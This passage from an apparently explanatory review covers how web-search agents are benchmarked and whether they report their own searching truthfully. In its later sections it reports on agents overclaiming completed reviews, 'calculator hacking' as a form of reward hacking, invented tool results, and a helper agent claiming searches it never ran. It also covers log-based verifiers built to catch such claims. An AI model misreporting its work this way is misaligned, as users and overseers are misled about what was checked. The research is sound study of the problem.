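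Background knowledge may explain some of the rest. An agent that does not know an answer may still know which universities are in West Bengal and use this to write a better query. It has less background knowledge to use when the events are new. Search engines may also be worse at finding recent, obscure pages. Human searchers solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions they tried and 31% of the LiveBrowseComp ones, so the new questions are probably not harder in general, but people and agents may find different things difficult.

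The rankings also changed less than the paper implies when it says that BrowseComp no longer reliably predicts performance. The rank correlation between BrowseComp and LiveBrowseComp was 0.74, compared with 0.87 between BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart. The same three models led both BrowseComp and LiveBrowseComp, although GPT-5.4 overtook Seed 2.0 for first place on LiveBrowseComp. DeepSeek v3.2 moved the most, from last to sixth.

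#### Replacing old questions

Later models learn the facts behind recent questions, so the questions need to be replaced. *EvoBrowseComp* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) automates question writing so that this can be done every year. One agent searches the live web for facts from 2026 and drafts a question. A second checks the new facts against other sources and discards older facts that are too well known. A third turns the draft into a graph of linked facts, looks for shortcuts to the answer, and tells the first agent what to change. Some clues may rely on older facts, but the final answer must depend on a new one.

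At each update, the researchers plan to give the questions to the best current models without tools, remove any question that most of the models answer correctly, and generate new questions with a later starting date.

The current version has 400 questions in English and 400 in Chinese. Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest on both, with 46.2% in English and 38.3% in Chinese. Without tools, it scored 9.0% in English and 14.0% in Chinese, so the paper's claim that accuracy without tools falls below 11% holds only for English. Steel.dev dates Opus 4.8's BrowseComp result to late May 2026, so the model may have learned some of that year's events during training.

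Low scores on this test can have causes other than poor searching. Wang and colleagues allowed 40 tool calls per question. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 34.5% in English at high reasoning effort but 16.5% at maximum effort, where it exceeded the limit on 75.5% of questions. Some questions are also faulty. When people checked a sample of 400, 87.8% met every criterion for accuracy and clarity. The researchers also acknowledge that they judge only the final answer, so they cannot tell careful research from a lucky guess.

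### When the first guess is wrong

An agent that starts from a guess must be able to abandon a bad one. Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (November 2026) tested whether models can do this in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* They collected wrong answers that models had given to BrowseComp-Plus questions without searching, then put each model's own wrong answer back into the conversation.

In the largest experiment, four open-weight models could not search and instead received passages the researchers chose. The wrong answer appeared as the assistant's hesitant guess, the assistant's confident answer, or a claim the user insisted on. When the passages were on topic but did not contain the answer, models that gave an answer repeated the confident error 81.8% of the time and the hesitant one 58.6% of the time.

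Most models usually corrected a confident error when given passages containing the answer. Gemma repeated the error in 0.6% of responses, Qwen3.5 in 2.1% and gpt-oss in 3.0%, but Nemotron repeated it in 27.5%, and in 49.1% when the user insisted.

Agents that had to search for themselves often did not get that far. Pagadala and colleagues ran Qwen3.5 and Nemotron on 100 questions with no first guess, a wrong one or a correct one. Both the wrong and correct guesses were hesitant. The wrong-guess column shows how often the agent gave the wrong candidate as its final answer.

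| Agent | First guess | Right (%) | Gave the wrong guess (%) | Opened a gold page (%) | Searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | None | 29 | 2 | 31 | 15.2 |
| Qwen3.5 | Wrong | 26 | 10 | 29 | 14.8 |
| Qwen3.5 | Correct | 46 | 2 | 38 | 13.3 |
| Nemotron | None | 13 | 3 | 9 | 8.4 |
| Nemotron | Wrong | 19 | 21 | 14 | 8.7 |
| Nemotron | Correct | 34 | 1 | 12 | 8.5 |

The two agents adopted wrong guesses for different reasons. Qwen3.5 adopted a wrong guess in ten cases. Its search results included a gold page in eight of them, but it opened the page in only three. Nemotron adopted a wrong guess in 21 cases, and no gold page appeared in its search results in any of them.

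A smaller experiment, with about 25 questions per agent, put a gold page at the top of the first results. Agents still opened a page with the decisive evidence in only 36% to 46% of attempts. Placing the decisive passage directly in the agent's context helped much more, raising accuracy by 51.0 points for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 for Nemotron compared with an uninformative passage. Nemotron gained less partly because it kept searching. In 19 of 51 attempts, it used all 20 rounds and gave no answer, even though it had the passage from the start.

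### Recalling an answer and then checking it

Starting from a remembered candidate answer can be good research. A librarian who recognizes a novel from a vague description will look up that title first. This method suits BrowseComp particularly well because its answers are easy to check.

The results for Qwen3.5 suggest that a guess does not have to be very reliable to be worth having. A correct guess raised its accuracy from 29% to 46%, while a wrong one lowered it to 26%. If a share $g$ of its guesses is correct, guessing first helps when

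$$46g + 26(1-g) > 29$$

This is true when more than 15% of the guesses are correct. The true threshold could be quite different, because each figure comes from only 100 questions and a three-point difference could easily be chance. Nemotron did slightly better even with a wrong guess. Qwen3.5 made about two fewer searches when its guess was correct.

But an agent can also use a correct guess in place of evidence. With a correct guess, Nemotron was right on 34% of questions but opened a gold page on only 12%, so it was right without opening one on at least 22%. Page previews or other documents may have supported some of these answers, while others may have just repeated the guess. Accuracy scores don't distinguish between the two.

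In the bread-making example, three agents could all give the right title:

| | Recalls and checks | Recalls and answers | Finds by searching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book answer | Right | Right | Wrong |
| Where the title first appears | In its reasoning | In its reasoning | In a search result |
| Clues supported by what it read | All | None | All |
| BrowseComp score | 1 | 1 | 1 |

To tell these agents apart, a benchmark has to record more than the answer and the number of searches:

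- **Closed-book answers:** what the same model says without tools, over several attempts at the same question.
- **The origin of the candidate:** whether the answer first appears in the agent's reasoning, in a query or in retrieved text. *FORT-Searcher*'s answer-before-evidence indicator covers this.
- **The text the agent received:** the pages in its search results, the pages it opened and the exact passages that entered its context. Qwen3.5's unopened pages would otherwise count as evidence found.
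- **Support for each clue:** which parts of the question those passages confirm. BrowseComp-Plus has labelled evidence that makes this possible.
- **How the attempt ended:** with an answer, an abstention or an exhausted budget.

Even a complete record cannot show whether the agent relied on a passage, because the agent might have given the same answer without reading it. Running the question again with the supporting documents removed would help. An agent that had been checking its guesses should become less confident or abstain, while one that had been relying on memory would give the same answer with the same confidence. BrowseComp's standard prompt already asks agents for their confidence, so it can be compared between the two runs.

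## Whether agents report the searching they actually did

A user usually sees an agent's final answer but not its trajectory. If the agent says it read three annual reports, the user must either trust it or check the log. SeekBench's count of premature answers measures whether agents had good evidence when they answered. It doesn't measure whether they described their work truthfully, since an agent can admit to a poor search, or answer correctly while claiming checks it never made.

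### How training can reward a false account

An exact-match reward does not depend on the agent's account of its work. Training can still change that account, because the tokens that describe the work get the same advantage as the rest of the trajectory.

In an invented example, a user asks an agent which of two ferry companies carried more passengers in 1931 and wants it to check both companies' records. The agent makes eight attempts and opens only one company's records each time. Half of its answers are right, so each right attempt has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one has an advantage of −1.

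| What the agent tells the user | Right attempts | Wrong attempts | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I checked both companies' records." | 3 | 1 | +2 |
| "I could check only one company's records." | 1 | 3 | −2 |

Training on this group makes the false claim more likely and the honest admission less likely, although the reward depends on neither. This happens if searches that go badly tend to produce both wrong answers and hesitant accounts. If false claims were equally common in right and wrong attempts, training would on average make them neither more nor less likely.

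Exact match cannot grade the long reports that some agents write, so developers often use a language model as the judge. A judge that sees only the report has to accept the agent's account of its own work. Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* that such a judge can reward convincing but false reports of success, and that agents can learn to exploit this. According to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI attributed its o3 model's false claims about its own actions to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful.

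### Checking an account against the log

To avoid this problem, Sanayei and colleagues built SAURON, a system that checks claims against the agent's log and the files the agent left behind. One language model, the investigator, looks through these records and proposes claims, each with a pointer to the passage that supports it. A separate verifier retrieves that passage. It compares exact values mechanically, and it sends claims that need interpretation to a model that is given only the claim and the cited passage. The verifier rejects a claim if its pointer doesn't match anything in the records. Only verified claims can support the final verdict.

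In one example, a user asks an agent to track February spending and update a savings report, and the agent replies that it has done so. The saved report lists $1,147 in Amazon purchases, but the account data the agent retrieved shows $1,832.48. A user who reads only the reply would not see this mismatch.

Sanayei and colleagues compared verifiers on 2,586 human-graded requirements from 100 personal-assistant tasks. They scored each verifier by F1, which combines the share of failures it found with the share of its reported failures that were real. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the underlying model, a judge that saw only the agent's reply scored 0.65. A verifier that could inspect the final files but not the log scored 0.92, and SAURON scored 0.96. The log mattered more for requirements about how the agent worked, where the three scores were 0.77, 0.90 and 0.97.

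The same approach could work for a search agent, although different claims would require different records:

| Claim in the answer | Record needed to check it |
|---|---|
| "I ran several searches." | The text of each query, to confirm that it was a search |
| "I read the 2024 annual report." | The page the agent opened and the text that entered its context |
| "The report gives a loss of £3 million." | The passage containing the figure |
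| "I checked all five annual reports." | A list of the five reports and a record of each one being opened |

Checking an agent's claims one by one can still miss an undisclosed gap in its search. Suppose a user asks for a review of five annual reports and the agent opens three. "I reviewed all five" would be a false claim, and "I could open only three" would be an honest admission. But the agent might also give conclusions about all five companies without mentioning which reports it read. Every sentence in that answer could be true, so to find the gap, a checker has to compare the log with the user's request as well as with the answer.

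### Calculator hacking

An agent whose log shows browser use may not have searched. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, OpenAI, June 2026) describes "calculator hacking", in which a model uses the browser tool for arithmetic while behaving as though it had performed a search. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1. A tally of browser calls would wrongly count these calculations as searches.

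Reposted accounts attribute the behaviour to a training reward for superficial use of the web tool, but this explanation is unconfirmed. OpenAI's paper calls the behaviour a new form of reward hacking, which is consistent with the explanation, but does not identify the reward responsible. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) lists it among deceptive behaviours as "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations" and gives no cause. If the explanation is right, a bonus for tool calls may not cure under-searching, because an agent can earn the bonus without looking anything up.

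Williams and colleagues tried to forecast how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave before its release. They took real conversations with GPT-5.2, removed the last reply and had GPT-5.4 write a new one. Another model then labelled each reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release, they applied the same labels to about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations. These are the rates for four behaviours that involve false accounts of the model's work, per 100,000 replies:

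| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Misstating tool results or inventing them | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Claiming to have finished a task when it had not | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Claiming to be working in the background | 16.0 | 12.1 | 8.3 |

The rate of calculator hacking had been forecast to fall, but it more than tripled. The forecast was wrong by a factor of about 21, the largest error for any behaviour. Williams and colleagues traced most of the error to differences between their test environment and the real product. They suspect the main cause was the software they used to generate replies, which they have since changed. The same environment gave an accurate forecast for false statements about tool results, so it did not distort every behaviour that involves tools.

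Calculator hacking was still rare, at about one reply in 2,800. Misstated or invented tool results were about six times as common. Both rates include replies that needed no search or tool, so the rates among replies that did use tools must be higher. Both rates also depend on how accurately a model labelled the replies. The sample covers only ChatGPT users who allowed OpenAI to use their data, and it excludes business accounts and conversations with attached files.

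### Claims of a complete review

Smyth and colleagues measured false accounts of completed work more directly, with a benchmark called OverclaimBench. They gave agents folders of files to review in five scenarios: planning a software team's work, checking mathematical proofs, auditing a billing service for security, reviewing a server configuration and deciding whether a payments service was ready to release. In the prompt, they asked the agent to explain what its review had covered. All the files in a scenario fit within each model's context window, so lack of space could not explain any unread files.

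They tested 12 models, mostly with 20 runs per scenario, totaling 1,140 runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three of the scenarios. A file counted as read if at least one line unique to it appeared in the agent's tool results, and files read by subagents (helper agents the main agent can start) counted too. Claude Opus 4.8 then compared the final answer with the list of files the agent had and had not read.

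Agents left at least one required file entirely unread in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those runs, the answer was misleading, meaning the agent either claimed a complete review or did not disclose the gap. About 55% of all runs therefore ended in a misleading answer.

To see whether the gaps mattered, Smyth and colleagues had planted one to four defects in each scenario.

| What the agent did | Share of all runs (%) | Planted defects missed (%) |
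|---|---|---|
| Read at least part of every file | 32.1 | 32.4 |
| Skipped files and claimed a complete review | 35.9 | 58.2 |
| Skipped files and did not disclose it | 18.7 | 42.0 |
| Skipped files and admitted it | 13.3 | 76.8 |

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had read part of every file. Agents reported 83.2% of defects when they had read all the relevant lines and only 1.8% when they had not, so the misses came from unread lines rather than from the false claim itself. The claim is harmful because it leads users to believe the files have been fully reviewed.

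The agents that reported skipping files missed the most defects, so an honest report doesn't mean the work was thorough. But users can see from it that the review needs finishing.

The way agents misled users varied between models. These are the results for four of them, as shares of their incomplete runs:

| Model | Claimed a complete review (%) | Did not disclose the gap (%) | Admitted the gap (%) |
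|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.0 | 0.0 | 41.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 73.6 | 1.9 | 24.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.6 | 37.3 | 5.1 |
| Grok 4.6 | 9.8 | 65.9 | 24.4 |

Grok 4.6 and Claude Fable 5 admitted their gaps about equally often, but a test that counted only explicit false claims would make Grok 4.6 look much more honest.

The test for reading a file is lenient, which probably makes these results too favourable to the agents. In 17.8% of the runs where the agent read something from every file, it read less than half of the lines. If it then claimed to have read everything in full, that would not count as overclaiming.

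Having more agents do the reading did not solve the problem. In a separate experiment with six Claude and GPT models, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited subagents. Requiring them made reviews more complete, but 83% to 100% of the reviews that were still incomplete were misleading, depending on the model. Among the Claude models, incomplete reviews were misleading more often with subagents than without.

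#### What training may have to do with it

Smyth and colleagues offer two explanations based on training. One is that graders cannot tell finished work from a convincing claim that it is finished, and may give lower scores to reports that admit a gap. The other is that training tasks were so easy that agents always did the work they reported. An agent could then learn to claim completion without learning that the claim has to be true, and this would show only on longer tasks.

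The researchers did not test either explanation. OverclaimBench does not compare the same model before and after reinforcement learning, so it cannot show that this training caused the overclaiming. It also tests file review rather than web search. Its overclaiming rates may be unusually high even for file review, because the researchers designed the scenarios to demand thorough reading and found that simpler ones did not reliably produce overclaiming. They also refined the scenarios mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Claude models.

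Training models to admit failure has had limited success. Smyth and colleagues note that OpenAI responded to o3's false claims by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The three GPT-5.6 models they tested came after that change and were still misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete runs. The models might have been misleading more often without this training, and training on impossible tasks may not teach an agent to admit that it stopped short on a task it could have finished.

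### A right answer with unsupported checking

*Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest example from web research. An agent had to find the title of an essay that a doctoral student in history wrote in 2008 about a nineteenth-century war. One clue was that the author gave seven talks on the Siege of Leningrad in 2018 and 2019. Other clues concerned the education of the author and of an academic thanked in the acknowledgements.

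The main agent asked a helper agent to find a historian who had given seven such talks. The helper named Alexis Peri and said its search had been comprehensive. But the log contains no tool calls by the helper, and several of the talks it listed were not clearly about the siege. The main agent accepted the result and said it had also confirmed the remaining clues. In its final answer, it gave the correct title, that of an essay on the Crimean War, and said it had independently verified every condition.

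An answer-only reward would give this attempt full marks. If the log is complete, the helper did no searching and its claim of verification was false. But Wang and colleagues acknowledge that real agent logs can have missing records, in which case the claim may be merely unsupported. A missing tool call is therefore weaker evidence against the claim than a recorded call that contradicts it.

The case comes from a collection of 2,790 trajectories by agents based on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Wang and colleagues divided each trajectory into stretches of work with a single goal, and experts marked the stretches in which a mistaken or unsupported claim affected the answer. Of the trajectories that ended with a correct answer, 36.9% contained at least one such error. The errors include misread sources and faulty calculations as well as false accounts of checking, so this percentage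 does not measure how often agents overclaim.

Errors were much more common after the search than during it. The experts found them in 2.9% of the stretches spent retrieving information, 60.5% of those spent choosing an answer, and 51.8% of those spent writing the final response. An agent can therefore search competently and still overstate the strength of its evidence.

Automatic checkers also performed poorly, even when given the whole trajectory. Wang and colleagues tested models on finding the errors in 1,000 trajectories, and the models' F1 scores ranged from 22% to 34%. In the essay case, many found no error, apparently because the final answer was right. A method called DRIFT, which lists the agent's claims and traces the support for each one, raised the scores to between 48% and 55%. SAURON's much higher score is not directly comparable, since it had a list of specific requirements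 to check, while these models had to work out where to look.

Neither of these projects measures how often search agents exaggerate the number or extent of their web searches. OverclaimBench compares claims with logs on a large scale, but only for files. Wang and colleagues cover web research, but none of their 18 error categories specifically covers agents misreporting their own searches. Smyth and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Ko and colleagues on "illusory completion in search agents", which they group with methods for checking individual claims against supporting actions or evidence.

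### Claims to have searched enough

An agent's claim to have searched enough is harder to check than a claim to have opened a file. The log records how much the agent examined, but the person checking must also judge how much was needed.

Each shopping task in *CAVEAT* has exactly one best product, which makes it easier to check an agent's claim that it searched enough. In a review of 200 trajectories, agents often made this claim in both failed and successful runs, although they had searched more broadly in the successful ones. Users can therefore infer little from the claim about whether the search was sufficient. The paper does not give a rate for these claims, so they may have been more common in one kind of run than in the other.

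GPT-5.6 Sol failed all 50 runs on the hard set after stopping on the first of 88 pages. Each page held only about 24 of the 2,112 products, and the website promoted products other than the best one. Without this promotion, the agent bought the best product in 90% of runs on the same tasks. The paper does not record what the agent said in each failed run, so the failures can be counted as 50 cases of stopping too early but not as 50 false statements.

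The researchers also tested whether agents would do better if they had to justify stopping. They gave the agent a verification tool that it could call before buying. To use it, the agent had to show from what it had found on the website that its search was sufficiently complete, and check whether any missing fact could change its choice. They ran each of the five hard tasks three times with GPT-5.6 Sol:

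| Help given to the agent | Bought the best product (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0 |
| Instructions to search broadly and verify | 13.3 |
| A fixed written list of the user's requirements | 6.7 |
| The verification tool | 66.7 |
| The list and the tool | 80.0 |

Justifying the search with evidence helped much more than instructions to be thorough, although the instructions also made agents work longer. In some runs, the agent searched more widely before it called the tool, so having the tool available may have changed when it was ready to stop. Each percentage comes from only 15 runs. The percentages measure what the agent bought, and the accuracy of the agent's statements about its search may not have improved as much.

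### When an agent finds nothing

"I found no evidence" can be a true statement about a search and still mislead the user about the world. How much it tells the user depends on how likely the search was to find the evidence if it existed. Let $e$ be the chance, before searching, that the evidence exists, and $r$ the chance that the search would find it if it did. If the search finds nothing, the chance that the evidence exists anyway is

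$$\frac{e(1-r)}{1-er}$$

Suppose a user thinks there is an even chance that a company once recalled a product. If the agent's search had a 90% chance of finding a recall notice if there had been a recall, finding nothing lowers the chance of a recall to about 9%. If the search had only a 20% chance of finding one, the chance of a recall is still about 44%. The agent can write "I found no recall notice" in both cases. These figures assume that the agent would not mistake something else for a recall notice.

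When a search finds nothing, the user needs to know its scope. A useful statement might be "I searched the company's website and the national recall register for notices from 2019 to 2024, and found none." The user can then see that the agent did not check foreign registers or earlier years. A failed search rarely justifies the much stronger claim that the company has never recalled the product. The agent should also say which pages it opened and which it saw only as search results, and mention any source it tried and failed to open.

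In another case from Wang and colleagues, an agent claimed that something was absent because a partial source did not mention it. The agent was asked which fruits in Janet Fish's painting *Embroidery from Uzbekistan* had also appeared on an ocean liner's breakfast menu in October 1949. It found a description of the painting that mentioned watermelon, pears and lemons, and treated this as a complete list. It later searched for pears and bananas in the painting, but concluded that there were no bananas and that the question probably confused the painting with another one. The correct answer was pears and bananas. To report its search honestly, the agent would have said that one written description did not mention bananas.

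Rewards for abstention, like rewards for right answers, can fail to account for how the agent searched. To restore the abstention lost in answer-only training, *EchoSpec* gives full reward for declining when the evidence is missing, regardless of how thoroughly the agent searched. An agent could earn this reward by guessing correctly that the evidence was missing, just as it can earn an exact-match reward by guessing the right answer.

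### Estimating how much is missing

An agent searching the web has to estimate how much it has missed because, unlike an agent reviewing a folder, it has no complete list of files to check against. *SeekerGym* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents make this estimate, using documents that cover a topic comprehensively as a stand-in for everything there is to find.

The benchmark, released in April 2026, has 120 Wikipedia articles and 80 survey papers on machine learning, divided into passages. The agent receives only the summary at the start of a document and writes queries to find the rest. Each query returns every passage that scores above 0.65 for similarity in meaning to the query. Completeness is the share of the document's passages that the agent has retrieved. For an article with 46 passages, which is about the average, finding 23 gives a completeness of 50%.

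The best agents retrieved only 42.5% of the passages from Wikipedia and 29.2% from the survey papers. An accurate estimate is therefore important, because an agent can return only true and relevant information and still leave out most of the topic. Kim and colleagues give the example of an agent that misses the studies on one side of a scientific dispute and reports a consensus.

They therefore ask the agent to estimate its own completeness from the passages it has found. Models tend to be consistently too high or too low, and larger reasoning models needed the least correction. To correct the estimates, Kim and colleagues use conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns past errors into a margin for new estimates. They collect cases in which they know the true completeness $c$ and compare it with the model's estimate $\hat{c}$. The error in each case is

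$$|c - \hat{c}|$$

They then choose a margin $\hat{q}$ large enough to cover about 90% of these errors. For a new search, the calibrated range runs from $\hat{c} - \hat{q}$ to $\hat{c} + \hat{q}$. For example, if an agent estimates that it has found 70% of the material and its margin is 20 percentage points, the range is 50% to 90%. A user who wants at least 60% should let the agent continue, because the lower end is below 60%. If the estimate later rises to 85%, the lower end is 65% and the agent can stop.

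Kim and colleagues report that the calibrated ranges reached the 90% target for every model on both sets of documents. This doesn't show that the models' estimates were good, because the method widens the margin until the ranges are right often enough. A model with poor estimates can meet the target with a range of 10% to 90%, which would be almost useless to someone deciding whether to continue. The width of the ranges therefore matters as much as how often they are right.

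Using the range to decide when to stop can also make the range less reliable. The 90% figure applies to cases that resemble those used for calibration. An agent that checks its estimate after every query and stops the first time it passes the threshold is more likely to stop when the estimate happens to be too high. The ranges it has when it stops could then be wrong more than 10% of the time.

The method also needs cases with a known answer. *SeekerGym* treats the document as complete, so anything the document omits does not count as missing. On the open web, nobody knows the full set of relevant pages, and a margin calculated from encyclopaedia articles may be too small for a subject whose evidence is scattered, disputed or in another language.
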